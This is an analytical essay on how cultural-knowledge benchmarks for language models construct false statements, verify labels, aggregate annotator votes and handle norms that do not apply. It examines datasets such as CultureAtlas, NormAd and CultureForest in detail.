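Writing one contradiction for each norm pairs every true statement with a matching false one, so there are equal numbers of each. Making one true and one false statement from each question has the same result. Elsetohy and colleagues do this in both English and a local language for each of their 1,977 questions, which gives 3,954 true and 3,954 false statements.

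Splitting a four-option question into separate statements gives one true statement and three false ones if only one option is right. Chiu and colleagues have 1,554 questions with one right answer and 142 with two to four, so their benchmark must contain between 1,838 and 2,122 true statements, or 27% to 31% of the total. Each scene in *CultureForest* has exactly one acceptable behaviour out of four.

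The yes-or-no questions about countries are even more lopsided. Each culture-specific norm has one "yes" answer and three "no" answers, while each universal norm has four "no" answers because it isn't specific to any country. A model that always answered "no" would be right 82% of the time. The statements that GPT-5.5 wrote for the same benchmark are all deliberately inaccurate. A model that rejected every statement would be right each time, but to get full credit it would also have to explain the error in its own words.

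| Test | True or "yes" | False or "no" | How they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CultureForest*, knowledge check | One per norm | One per norm | Pairs |
| Elsetohy and colleagues | 3,954 | 3,954 | Pairs |
| Chiu and colleagues | 1,838 to 2,122 | 4,662 to 4,946 | Groups of four |
| *CultureForest*, scenes | 5,378 | 16,134 | Groups of four |
| Liang and colleagues, country questions | 2,348 | 10,944 | Groups of four |
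| Liang and colleagues, written statements | 0 | 5,671 | No true counterparts |
| Fung and colleagues | Not published | Not published | Same topic only |

Designers can choose to have equal numbers of true and false statements. Chiu and colleagues could have done this for their 1,554 questions with one right answer by keeping only one wrong option for each. But they would have lost two chances per question to catch a model that accepts too many statements as true. With three false statements, a model gets credit for accepting that Vietnamese grandparents give money only if it also rejects cards, snacks and educational materials.

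Free invention doesn't set a fixed ratio of false to true statements. The prompt uses the plural "norms", so one true statement could lead to several false ones, and the automatic checks then remove some of them. The published scores for CultureAtlas imply that at least 30% of its test statements are false, though the actual share could be much higher. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 accepted 77.1% of the true statements, and 63.6% of the statements it accepted were true, so it must have accepted about 44 false statements for every 100 true statements in the test.

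## How do designers know that a false statement is false?

Usually they don't know for certain. No source lists the customs that people don't have, so a designer who labels an invented custom "false" is inferring that it probably doesn't exist because nobody seems to have recorded it.

### A missing custom may still exist

Researchers who build knowledge bases, which are large collections of statements that computers can search, have dealt for decades with the question of whether a missing statement is false. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the collection is false. This works for a railway timetable, because a train that isn't listed doesn't run. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be true or false. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a knowledge base with 500 songs by Bob Dylan. If somebody asks whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu,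 the right answer is "maybe", unless the knowledge base names another composer.

Encyclopedias and etiquette guides record only some of a culture's customs. Wikipedia's editors don't try to list every custom in Bhutan, so a ceremonial robe that appears in no article may still exist.

*Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) describes both assumptions as somewhat extreme, since many statements are missing because they are false. A common compromise is to treat a knowledge base as complete only in some areas. Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues (2022), in *UnCommonSense*, tested a version of this on everyday things such as elephants and vinegar. To find false statements about elephants, their program looks up similar animals, such as tigers, lions and horses. It then collects statements the knowledge base contains about those animals but not about elephants, for example that they can jump.

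Some of these candidates are true of elephants as well, so the program runs two plausibility checks. It drops a candidate that closely resembles a recorded fact about elephants, and one that a language model associates with elephants. It ranks the rest by how many of the similar animals they apply to. Crowd workers then judged two results for each of 200 concepts:

| Source of the "false" statements | Share that were actually true | Informativeness (0 to 1) |
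|---|---|---|
| Anything missing from the knowledge base | 7% | 0.07 |
| Full method | 25% | 0.50 |
| Full method without the plausibility checks | 49% | 0.38 |
| GPT-3, a 2020 language model | 63% | 0.30 |

The first method looks safest only because most of its statements are nonsense, such as that rabbits are related to bribery. Statements that tested real knowledge were mislabelled far more often, even after the checks. Cultural norms are probably even harder to label, because very few crowd workers could say whether Bhutanese monks bless the thread for a festival robe, while most have some idea whether elephants can jump.

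### Most customs don't rule each other out

Designers can avoid the open-world problem if a known custom rules out the invented one. If people in Barbados drive on the left, the statement that they drive on the right is false. If people in Macao think the number four is unlucky, designers can safely label as false the statement that a gift of money containing a four brings luck.

Most customs allow more than one practice. People in one town can greet each other with handshakes, kisses or nods, and red envelopes can go to teachers as well as to unmarried relatives.

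*CultureForest* partly solves the problem by sorting norms by strictness, according to whether it is "ever acceptable" to break them ("yes", "sometimes" or "no"). The benchmark excludes norms that everyone may freely break, and each of its scenes involves at least one norm that nobody may break. A statement that contradicts a strict norm is safely false, but this doesn't help with an invented custom on a different point. For example, the ban on pork doesn't show which sweets a Muslim family in Jakarta serves to guests.

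Another solution is to expect several right answers. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of everyday knowledge for which native speakers could give up to three answers to each question about their own region, such as when people have dinner. This suits customs much better than a single right answer, but it makes false statements harder to write, because the designer has to avoid all the right answers, not just the most common one.

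### The two checks in CultureAtlas

Fung and colleagues used a language model to invent customs, so they faced the open-world problem with every false statement. They added two automatic checks. First, they used GPT-4 to flag statements that were "absurd and/or very hard to believe", and discarded those. Second, a program searched the web for relevant text and discarded any statement that the text supported. Human judges approved 81.1% of the invented statements before the checks, 90.1% after the first check and 92.0% after both.

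The first check removes absurd customs but doesn't test whether a statement is false. Absurd customs are the ones that designers can most safely call false, so removing them should make the remaining labels less reliable. Suppose a model invents 100 customs, of which 20 happen to be real and 30 are absurd. The check would raise the share of "false" labels that are wrong from 20% (20 of 100) to 29% (20 of 70).

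The approval rate nevertheless rose by nine points. The judges may have rejected absurd statements as poor test questions, or the rise may be due to chance. The judges' guidelines don't make clear which explanation is right. They list "contradicting known norms" as an example of a fault in a false statement, although designers want false statements to contradict known norms. Fung and colleagues may have meant a statement whose "false" label contradicts a known norm.

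The web search is more relevant, but it can find no support for two reasons. The custom may not exist, or nobody may have described it on a page that the program found. The second reason is much more likely for small groups. Suppose again that 20 out of 100 invented customs are real:

| | Search finds 90% of real customs | Search finds 10% of real customs |
|---|---|---|
| Real customs removed | 18 | 2 |
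| Statements left | 82 | 98 |
| Real customs still labelled "false" | 2 (2.4%) | 18 (18.4%) |

The first column might describe Japan, and the second the Bugun or the Apatani, two small peoples in north-eastern India for whom CultureAtlas has seven and six entries respectively. Approval rates could differ greatly between such groups even though the overall rate is 92.0%.

Some doubtful statements passed both checks. Fung and colleagues print seven false statements in their analysis of errors, and at least three are questionable:

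- **People in India commonly mix rice with chutney.** In Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, rice is the centre of the meal and people mix other dishes into it, including pachadi, a kind of chutney.
- **Malay people commonly greet each other with "Khabar".** The usual greeting is "Apa khabar?", literally "What news?". Whether the shortened version is false depends on how strict the reader is.
- **Society in Kuwait City is "highly strict about traditions".** This is too vague to be clearly true or false. Fung and colleagues also report no documents about particular places within Kuwait, so they had little to compare it with.

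Vicuna-13B, one of the models tested, rejected the chutney statement. The paper counts this as a success and describes the statement as a misconception. Somebody from Hyderabad who accepted it would have been marked wrong. The seven statements are not a random sample, so three out of seven is not an estimate of the error rate, but a web search should have caught the chutney error.

### How strong is the evidence for the labels?

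Ten statements rated by five judges give 50 votes, so each approval rate should be a multiple of 2%. Of the three rates for false statements, only the final 92.0% (46 votes) fits. The earlier 81.1% and 90.1% don't fit, nor does the 93.2% for true statements.

A simple share of votes can round to 90.1% only if there are at least 71 votes, and to 49.5%, the figure for the original Wikipedia sentences, only if there are at least 91. If every step had the same number of votes, that number would have to be at least 323 to produce all five published percentages, more than six times the 50 that the paper's description implies.

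If each step really had only ten statements, the improvement from 81.1% to 92.0% would be about one statement. The 1.9 points gained after the web search would be less than one vote out of 50. Even 323 votes per step would be too few to show that the search helped.

Fung and colleagues also report an agreement of 0.79 between the judges but don't name the statistic. The figure suggests the judges mostly gave the same answers, but people can agree without knowing much. Five people who know little about Bhutan might all reject the invented "Khyenkhor Robes" because the name sounds made up.

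Fung and colleagues defend their automatic labels by arguing that human labels would have their own bias, because most people on many crowdsourcing platforms are American or Western. They call the benchmark a first step and suggest comparing it with human-written statements.

This defence is reasonable for the smallest groups, but less so for large countries. *NormViz* (2026), a benchmark of paired images that show people following or breaking a norm, had three people from the relevant country check every pair. Its 8,456 pairs, from 16 countries, required about 25,000 sets of judgements. Checking each of the 10,000 test statements in CultureAtlas three times would require 30,000. That number is manageable, so the main difficulty is finding people from more than 2,500 groups.

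Only 38.6% of the image pairs passed. Some failed because the image didn't match its description, so we can't compare this figure directly with the 92.0% for CultureAtlas. Still, the figure suggests that local people reject a lot of material that automatic filters let through.

### What would a perfect judge score?

Wrong labels would keep even a judge who knew every custom in the world from a perfect score. If the approval rates are accurate, 6.8% of the statements labelled true are false, and 8% of those labelled false are true. On a test with equal numbers of each, this judge would agree with 93.2% of the "true" labels and 92% of the "false" ones, for an accuracy of 92.6%.

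The perfect judge's F-score would also be 92.6%. The version of ChatGPT that Fung and colleagues tested scored 93.1%. The table shows how this could happen on a test with 100 statements of each kind.

| | Accepts, of 100 labelled true | Accepts, of 100 labelled false | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 93.2 | 8 | 92.1% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| ChatGPT | 90.6 | 4 | 95.8% | 90.6% | 93.1% |

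The perfect judge accepts all eight real customs labelled "false" and loses credit for each one. ChatGPT accepts only four statements with that label, so it must have rejected at least four of those customs and gained credit for each. The web search may have made this more likely, because it removes the real customs that are easy to find online and leaves the obscure ones, which a model trained on web text is also unlikely to recognize.

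One of the two assumptions behind this calculation is that the test has equal numbers of true and false statements, but Fung and colleagues don't publish the numbers. With 44 false statements for every 100 true ones, about the lowest ratio that fits their results, the perfect judge's F-score would be almost 95%.

The other assumption is that every rejected statement has the wrong label. The judges could also reject a true statement because it had an unclear pronoun or wasn't specific to a culture. If all the rejected true statements were only unclear, and the perfect judge still understood them, its F-score would be 96.2%. The small sample adds uncertainty, so the real ceiling could be well below 90% or close to 100%.

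Wrong labels mattered little for the open models that Fung and colleagues tested, because the best of them had an F-score of 73.7%. But if one stronger model scores 92% and another 94%, the second may know more customs, or its answers may just match more of the benchmark's wrong labels.

The approval rates imply an average error rate of 7.4%, which is somewhat high but not unusual. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites estimated error rates of at least 3.3% for ten standard test sets and 6.49% for MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. Its own audit of 15 Arabic test sets removed 5.3% of the questions.

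That audit only examined questions on which at least one strong model disagreed with the label, so it would miss a real custom labelled "false" if every model rejected it. Poorly documented customs are a likely source of such errors.

### Does the neighbouring country have the norm too?

Moving a norm to another country creates a similar problem. Liang and colleagues give the rule against standing chopsticks upright, which resembles a funeral ritual, as an example of a Chinese norm. Their yes-or-no questions use one nearby wrong country and two distant ones. For a Chinese norm, the nearby country comes from the rest of their East Asian group, which is Japan, Vietnam and South Korea. All three have the same taboo, so the "no" label is doubtful whichever one the benchmark uses.

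The question's wording makes this worse. Under its definition, a norm is "specifically tied" to a country if people there would be expected to follow it and people in most other cultures would not, so the correct answer for Japan is "yes".

Liang and colleagues don't describe any check that the nearby country lacks the norm. Three annotators reviewed every norm, and all three agreed on each of the 172 East Asian norms in the final set. But they saw only the norm, its source and its label, and judged whether the label, "universal" or "culturally specific", was right. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that a nearby country lacks the norm, since the chopstick rule is culturally specific even if four countries share it. The researchers also merged equivalent norms and recorded all their sources. This record could have revealed some shared norms, but they don't mention using it to choose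 the nearby countries.

Shared norms would make well-informed models look worse. If the nearby country shared one norm in five, a model that knew every custom would correctly answer "yes" for that country on those norms, and the benchmark would count each answer as an error. The resulting 20% error rate would be higher than that of 14 of the 21 tested models.

Liang and colleagues found that all 21 models wrongly accepted the nearby country more often than either of the distant ones. They conclude that models know the broad geography of cultures but confuse similar countries. But models that weren't confused would show the same pattern if nearby countries shared some of the norms. In a multiple-choice version of the task, people also chose the nearby country more often, for 8% of the norms compared with 4% for a distant one. Liang and colleagues see this as support for their choice of wrong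 answers, but we would also expect it if some of those answers were right.

The same problem affects the statements that GPT-5.5 wrote by attributing a norm to a nearby country. A statement that only the Japanese have the chopstick taboo is false, but a statement that describes it as Japanese table manners is true. The benchmark classifies a model's response as "harmful" if the model accepts either. The models gave "harmful" responses to between 41% and 71% of these statements.

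Shared norms are unlikely to explain every case in which a model accepts a statement labelled false. OpenAI's o3-mini accepted 44% of these statements. Even if one in five of them was actually true and o3-mini accepted all of those, it would still have accepted 30% of the false ones.

NormAd makes a similar assumption. Its "neutral" stories depend on a rule from another group of cultures not applying, as Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) explain in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*.

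Ousidhoum and colleagues checked for shared customs in their multiple-choice questions, which also use answers from other countries as wrong options. Annotators flagged a question for removal if more than one option was correct for the region. Liang and colleagues could do the same for each of their 2,348 culture-specific norms by asking someone from the nearby country whether people there follow it too.

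## Who decides the label when people disagree?

Local people are the best judges of whether a custom exists, but they don't always agree. One person in Guangzhou may say that employers give red envelopes at New Year, while a colleague says that only relatives do. A true-or-false test allows only one answer per statement, so its designers need a rule for turning several opinions into one gold label. CultureAtlas mostly avoids the problem because a program set its labels and people checked only small samples.

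### Three ways of counting votes

Chiu and colleagues recruited five annotators for each country or region through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The annotators had to be nationals who had lived mainly in the country before the age of 18. For each question, they could tick one or more of the four options, answer that none was correct, or answer that they didn't know. An option counted as correct if at least four of the five annotators ticked it, and the researchers dropped any question without such an option. This cut the set from more than 3,000 questions to 1,696.

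Under this rule, a statement needs four votes to be labelled "true" and is otherwise labelled "false". Suppose all five annotators say that Chinese people usually eat with chopsticks, and three of them also tick "spoon". "Spoon" is then labelled "false", although most of the annotators think it is correct. The strict threshold makes the "true" labels more reliable, but these are less than a third of the total. The researchers could have made the "false" labels more reliable too by dropping every option with two or three votes.

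Elsetohy and colleagues had three native speakers from each country answer every question in the local language. These verifiers had not written the questions and did not see the intended answers. All three chose the same option for a reported average of 90.9% of the questions, although the 20 published country figures average 90.7%. Agreement ranged from 87.0% in South Africa to 94.8% in China. If the verifiers answered independently, each must have chosen the common answer about 97% of the time.

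The researchers discussed disputed questions with the writers and verifiers, then changed the label or revised the question. The verifiers disagreed on roughly 180 questions, but the finished benchmark has only 23 fewer questions than the 2,000 its templates allow, so most of the disputed ones must have stayed in.

The 90.9% figure is good evidence for the multiple-choice answers but weaker evidence for the true-or-false labels. The verifiers chose the best of four options, and nobody asked them whether the distractor used in the false statement might also be true. The figure also covers questions about surnames and provinces, which people probably agree on more easily than manners.

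Liang and colleagues had three reviewers check whether each norm was correctly labelled "universal" or "culturally specific". They kept a norm if at least two reviewers agreed with its proposed label, which left 3,323 of 4,345 norms (76.5%).

### Confirming a label is easier than assigning one

Chiu's annotators and Elsetohy's verifiers had to find an answer themselves, while Liang's reviewers only had to decide whether to object to an answer they were given. A reviewer who can see that a norm comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has little reason to dispute the label "universal".

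These reviewers were unanimous on 93.0% of the universal norms in the released benchmark, and on 98.6% to 100% of the norms from each group of cultures. Liang and colleagues also ran a harder check, in which two people labelled 100 of the released norms from the text alone. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78.

Cohen's kappa shows how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

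κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two people's labels for the 100 norms had a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level. Half of the norms had the label "universal". If each person also called about half of them universal, they would agree on about 50 by chance, and a kappa of 0.78 would mean that they agreed on about 89. After a third person settled the disagreements, the resulting labels still differed from the benchmark's on six norms.

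The two people who labelled the norms from scratch disagreed on about 11 in 100. On a sample with the same mix, two of the original reviewers would have disagreed on fewer than three. The proposed labels probably explain some of this gap, but not necessarily all of it. The original reviewers of culture-specific norms knew the culture first-hand, whereas the later pair had a general background in cross-cultural research. The released norms had also passed a vote that removed those that most reviewers disputed.

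Liang and colleagues say they discarded 1,022 norms because three reviewers could not resolve their ambiguity. But three people choosing between two labels always produce a majority. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), for example, three annotators reached a majority on all 500 test questions with two labels, but on only 477 with four. So if a norm failed the vote, at least two reviewers must have rejected its label.

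If reviewers had been equally likely to accept or reject each of the 1,022 excluded norms, about as many others would have passed, roughly three-quarters of them by two votes to one, but only 85 of the released norms have a two-to-one vote. The reviewers may have firmly rejected most of the 1,022, which would mean the proposed labels were wrong rather than ambiguous. Some may also have been duplicates that the researchers merged.

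People who review a proposed label don't always accept it. In *VideoNorms* (2025), a benchmark about norms in television shows, annotators edited 18% to 26% of the fields in the candidate annotations for American shows and 42% to 53% for Chinese ones. But a label that survives review may not be the one people would have chosen. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had five people relabel items from a test of whether a sentence follows from a picture. The new majority label matched the original for 69% to 83% of the items, depending on the label.

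Kappa can be misleading when reviewers approve nearly every label. If two reviewers each approve 95 of 100 labels and reject a different five, they agree on 90. Two people approving labels at random at the same rate would agree on 90.5 on average, so kappa is slightly below zero. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports plain percentages instead because both annotators approved more than 90% of its items. In some of the countries in *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025), the annotators approved every norm, so kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. *VideoNorms* uses a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement in advance, at 50% when there are two labels. The two reviewers in the example would score 0.8 on this version.

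### What does an agreement filter remove?

The case for an agreement filter is that it makes labels reliable. If a single annotator has a 10% chance of wrongly ticking an option, one label in ten will be wrong. The chance that at least four out of five annotators independently make the same mistake is about one in 2,000. A filter also removes questions that nobody could score fairly. If 60% of a country's people say a custom exists and 40% say it doesn't, even a model with accurate information about this split has no correct answer to give.

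The chance that a voting rule rejects a custom depends on how widely people share the custom. The table shows how often a custom would pass under two of the voting rules if the annotators were a random sample of the population.

| Share of people who say the custom exists | Passes with four of five votes | Passes with two of three votes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 90% | 92% | 97% |
| 80% | 74% | 90% |
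| 70% | 53% | 78% |
| 60% | 34% | 65% |
| 50% | 19% | 50% |

Under the stricter rule, a custom that 70% of people recognise has a slightly better than even chance of passing. A regional custom that only 38% of the whole country follows has a 7% chance of passing a national vote, however common it is in its own region. The rule doesn't guarantee agreement either, since a custom that divides the country in half still passes almost one time in five.

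Voting can also remove or misrepresent norms that are changing. Suppose older people expect dinner guests to arrive on time and younger people expect them half an hour late. A group of three younger and two older annotators would not reach four votes for either answer, so the question would be dropped. A group of five younger annotators would label lateness as the custom of the whole country.

The second outcome is a real possibility because annotators are rarely a random sample. Before filtering, 53% of Chiu's annotators in North Africa were students and 67% were men. Bangladesh had fewer than 30 active annotators on Prolific, and the researchers recruited five of them to represent a country of about 170 million people. People with similar backgrounds tend to make the same mistakes, so the one-in-2,000 estimate is too optimistic.

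The filter also affects how models compare with people. Chiu and colleagues report a human accuracy of 92.4%, but only on questions where people had already agreed. If that figure comes from the same votes that set the labels, it could hardly have fallen below 80% on the multiple-choice version.

AlKhamissi and colleagues list six collections, including NormAd, that take the majority vote as the truth, and object that this treats disagreement as noise. They are right that the disagreement gets lost, but a designer who keeps contested norms needs either a different kind of question or more precise wording. A designer who removes them could at least publish how many were removed, by country and topic.

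### When two countries vote on the same sentences

In *Culturally Aware Natural Language Inference*, Huang and Yang (2023) measured how much a label depends on who does the rating. They collected 900 short texts about everyday behaviour, most of them written by ChatGPT and edited by hand. They attached three possible conclusions to each text, which gave the 2,700 pairs in their dataset, CALI. Online workers, 125 in the United States and 35 in India, then rated how likely each conclusion was to be true, given the text.

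In one pair, a customer leaves a tip for the waiter, and the conclusion is that the customer was satisfied with the excellent service. In India, where tipping is optional, the tip suggests that the customer was pleased, but it is weak evidence of that in the United States, where tipping is customary.

Huang and Yang discarded 30% of the pairs because neither group reached 75% agreement. On about 30% of the rest, the two groups gave different labels, and at least one group considered the conclusion clearly true or clearly false. The researchers looked for norms on which the two countries were likely to differ, so the second figure is not an estimate for everyday sentences in general. But the result does show that a vote within one country can produce a firm label that would change if the vote were held elsewhere.

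Older datasets contain labels that depend on culture, with no record of whose culture they reflect. Huang and Yang found one in SNLI, a widely used test of whether one sentence follows from another. The text describes a boy hitting a ball with a bat, and according to the gold label, it follows that he is playing baseball, but many Indian readers would think of cricket first.

Most tests of cultural norms avoid this problem by naming a country in the statement. An American and an Indian can both accept that people in the United States usually tip. But naming the country doesn't settle which of its inhabitants should vote on the label. Even within Huang and Yang's two groups, agreement was moderate at best. A version of kappa for more than two raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.58 among the Americans and from 0.29 to 0.51 among the Indians, depending on the label.

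### How much do people in one country agree?

*Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) applied the four-out-of-five rule separately in five regions of India. Five people from each region answered 611 open questions about everyday life, such as what people usually give to new parents. Every region reached agreement internally on 132 questions, but all five regions gave the same answer to only 52 of these (39.4%).

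The other 80 questions matter most here, because people agreed within each region but not across the country. When asked about games at harvest festivals, people in the south named jallikattu, a contest with bulls, while people in central India named kite flying. If all five of a benchmark's Indian annotators came from the south, jallikattu would be labelled an Indian custom, but if they came from different regions, the question would probably be dropped. Chiu and colleagues had little control over which regions their annotators came from, since Prolific let them recruit by region or ethnic group only in the United States and the United Kingdom.

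The 39.4% probably understates how much Indians have in common. Madhusudan and colleagues counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about festive fabrics. For the gift to new parents, the answer from the north was "jewelry" and the answer from the south was "bangles", which are a kind of jewellery. People would agree more often if they chose from four fixed options. But some answers differed in more than wording, such as a contest with bulls and kite flying.

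Agreement also varied by topic. All five regions gave the same answer to 22.6% of the questions about traffic and transport, but to only 6.0% of those about food and 1.8% about festivals and rituals. Keeping only the questions on which all regions agree would therefore favour traffic questions over those about food and festivals, which many people think of as culture.

Small samples exaggerate some of these differences. If 80% of people in every region followed the same custom, it would pass the vote in all five regions only 22% of the time. This objection applies less to the 132 questions on which every region agreed.

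In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found another reason to be careful with agreement. They recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and showed them scenes based on norms from NormAd and CultureAtlas. In each scene, a character could follow the local norm or a personal preference. At an Indian dinner, for example, the character could follow the norm and wait for the host, or start eating while the food was hot. The participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate.

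Annotators agreed least about scenes in their own country. Borah and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people see more variety in their own group than in others. The annotators were choosing between a norm and a preference, not judging whether the norm exists, so the result doesn't apply directly to true-or-false labels. But it suggests that high agreement can come from unfamiliarity with a culture rather than knowledge of it. For example, five foreigners might agree that Indians always wait for the host, when Indians would remember dinners at which nobody did.

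### Can a benchmark keep the disagreement?

Publishing the votes is an alternative to filtering. Liang and colleagues do this for all their released norms and provide "soft" labels based on the share of reviewers who chose each answer. This is of limited use because 97.4% of the votes were unanimous and the published votes exclude the norms that failed. Tonga and colleagues keep contested statements and average the yes-or-no answers of two native speakers. These averages can be used to estimate the quality of a whole collection, but they don't provide a label for a statement on which the two speakers disagree.

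A test could also compare a model's confidence with the share of people who accept a statement. A model would do well if it gave a probability of about 60% to a custom that 60% of people recognise. Current evidence suggests many models would do badly. Chiu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, gave its answer a probability above 90% for 91.8% of the statements. Borah and colleagues checked whether six models' answers varied more on the scenes that divided people, and the highest correlation was only 0.24.

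## What happens to norms that do not apply or hold only sometimes?

A vote can't settle every statement, because some aren't well described as either true or false. Suppose a married couple in Guangzhou visit their unmarried cousins without bringing red envelopes. They have broken the custom if it is New Year, but the custom doesn't apply in July. Perhaps only some local families expect envelopes for adult cousins, or nobody knows what local families expect.

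A test with two labels has to fit all these cases into "yes" and "no", and the result depends on the question:

| Visit without envelopes | Did the couple follow the custom? | Was this acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| At New Year | No | No |
| In July | No | Yes |
| At New Year, but only some families keep the custom | Depends on the family | Depends on the family |
| At New Year, but nobody knows the local custom | Unknown | Unknown |

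The July visit gets the same label as a breach of the custom under the first question, and the same label as a New Year visit with envelopes under the second. Neither label shows that the custom did not apply.

### A third label

In *NormAd*, Rao and colleagues gave irrelevant norms a label of their own. Their etiquette stories, known as NormAd-ETI, cover 75 countries. The corrected version has 2,615 stories, of which 943 have the label "Yes" (the behaviour is acceptable), 875 "No" and 797 "Neutral". The model reads each story with one of three kinds of context and answers "Yes", "No" or "Neither":

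- a specific rule, such as "avoid eating with your left hand"
- an abstract value and a country, such as "hygiene in dining" and India
- only the name of a country

GPT-4-turbo wrote the stories from entries in the Cultural Atlas, which *CultureForest* also uses. The "Yes" and "No" stories are about rules from the country itself. The researchers paired each Neutral story with a rule from a different cluster on a map that sorts countries into eight clusters by culture and history, so that the rule would be about something else. They prompted the model for a character who "disregards a completely different Rule-of-Thumb". A character in a Neutral story may therefore behave badly, as long as the paired rule doesn't cover that behaviour.

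In one Neutral story, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of the meal to another friend who turns up unexpectedly. The story is paired with the rule that it is okay to compliment the food whatever one thinks of it. "Neither" is a sensible answer for anyone who sees this rule. But if the prompt gives only the word "Mexico" instead of the rule, the question becomes whether people in Mexico may share their lunch. Most readers would answer "Yes", which the benchmark would mark as wrong.

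Human checks of the labels don't cover this problem. Two graduate students who could see the rules gave the expected answer for 98% of the Neutral stories. Students from India, China and South Korea also did well when given a value and a country, but they saw only about a dozen Neutral stories. No human took the test with only the country name. The best models scored between 51% and 56% in that version, which Rao and colleagues took as evidence that models adapt poorly to different cultures.

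### Two decisions in one answer

Singh and colleagues repeated the test with five small open models, of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and two much stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Average accuracy was 78.4% when the models were given a specific rule and 54.6% when they were given only a country. Recall for Neutral stories, the share they answered "Neither", fell from 47.0% to 4.8%.

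Neutral stories account for just over half of the lost accuracy, although they make up less than a third of the test. Most of the rest comes from "No" stories, for which recall fell from 92% to 66%, so the models also missed many real breaches of etiquette when they were not given the rule.

The third label can distort a model's score, as Gemini's results show. When given only a country name, Gemini never answered "Neither" for any of the 797 Neutral stories. It judged about 94% of the other stories correctly, but its overall accuracy was 65.3%. Even a model that judged every "Yes" and "No" story correctly would score only 69.5% if it never recognised a Neutral one.

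The original question asks the model to decide both whether a norm applies to the situation (applicability) and, if it does, whether the behaviour follows it (conformity). Singh and colleagues tested each with a separate question. For applicability, they removed the sentence at the end of each story that asks whether the action was acceptable, and asked the model only whether the rule, or the country's norms, "bear on" the character's action. For conformity, they used only the 1,818 stories labelled "Yes" or "No", and the model had to choose one of those two answers. The table gives the averages for the seven models, with applicability and conformity in Youden's J, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

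| Context | Applicability (J) | Conformity (J) | Neutral recall, original question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rule | 0.629 | 0.876 | 47.0% |
| Value and country | 0.237 | 0.679 | 14.1% |
| Country name | 0.045 | 0.534 | 4.8% |

Given only a country name, models could still often tell good manners from bad, but they could hardly tell Neutral stories from the rest. Singh and colleagues explain that a story is Neutral only in relation to a particular rule, which the prompt leaves out. The country name doesn't help either, because in the corrected version it is never the country for which the Neutral story was written.

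The wording of the applicability question adds to the problem. Every country has norms about visiting, eating and giving presents, which are the main subjects of the stories. A judge who knew every custom would say that the country's norms bear on nearly every story, including the Neutral ones, and would have a J of about 0. So the score of 0.045 doesn't show that models are bad at recognising which norms are relevant. The fall in conformity is better evidence of missing knowledge, since a "Yes" or "No" story still has a right answer when the model sees only the country.

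### One story with three contexts

In story 1818, Maria arrives early at someone's home, greets the host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The paired rule is to dress neatly and avoid old or dirty clothes, and the gold label is "Neutral". The story was written for Austria, but the country in the prompt is Peru.

When the prompt included the rule, GPT-5.6 answered "Neither", which is correct because the story has nothing to do with clothes. When the prompt gave "personal presentation" and Peru instead, it answered "Yes", which is easy to defend because a warm greeting and a thank-you could count as presenting oneself well. When the prompt gave only "Peru", it answered "No", possibly because Maria arrived early and hosts in much of Latin America expect guests after the stated time. Mistral-7B, one of the small models, answered "Yes" all three times.

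The benchmark counts five of these six answers as wrong, but only Mistral's "Yes" when the prompt included the rule about clothes is clearly a mistake. When the prompt mentions only Peru, a well-informed person could argue for "Yes" or "No" but would have no reason to choose "Neither".

### Does it help to define "Neither"?

The original prompt has no instructions for when to answer "Neither". A model could choose it because the rule is irrelevant, the case is borderline or the model can't determine the answer. Singh and colleagues tried four other versions of the question. The table shows the average results, with overall accuracy for the new versions calculated from their other figures.

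| Version | Neutral recall, rule shown | Accuracy on other stories, rule shown | Overall accuracy, rule shown | Overall accuracy, country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 92% | 78% | 55% |
| Vague hint about "Neither" | 66% | 89% | 82% | 53% |
| Defines "Neither" | 80% | 79% | 79% | 54% |
| Defines all three answers | 73% | 93% | 87% | 55% |
| Four answers covering both decisions | 94% | 55% | 67% | 46% |

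Defining only the "Neither" option raised Neutral recall by 33 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the other stories by 13. Overall accuracy barely changed because the other stories are more than twice as numerous. Part of the gain in recall probably came from encouraging models to use the option, since the vague hint, which told them to choose it if the situation was neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable, raised recall by 19 points.

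Defining all three answers worked much better, raising Neutral recall by 26 points without worsening results on the other stories. This was probably because the definitions included criteria for choosing "Yes" or "No" as well as for not choosing them.

Singh and colleagues conclude that no single question can replace their two separate ones. The evidence is strong for prompts that contain only a country name, because none of the new versions improved overall accuracy on them. With the four-answer version, models identified 69% of the Neutral stories but also treated 59% of the others as Neutral.

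The case for asking a separate question about applicability is weaker when the rule is visible. With all three answers defined, the single question separated Neutral stories from the rest with a J of 0.68, slightly better than the separate question's 0.629.

### Small models confuse "irrelevant" with "wrong"

Asking separately whether a rule applies only helps if the model keeps that decision separate from its "Yes" or "No" judgment. "Yes" and "No" stories are equally relevant to their rules, so a model should mark rules as inapplicable equally often for both. With the rule visible, the two frontier models' rates for the two kinds of story differed by no more than one percentage point. The five small models marked rules as inapplicable more often for "No" stories, by an average of 38 percentage points.

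In one "No" story, for example, the rule is to plan ahead and arrive within the agreed time. Alice confirms a time and then arrives ten minutes late. The rule applies to her because she confirmed a time, but a model that confuses whether a rule applies with whether it was followed may label it as not applicable because she broke it.

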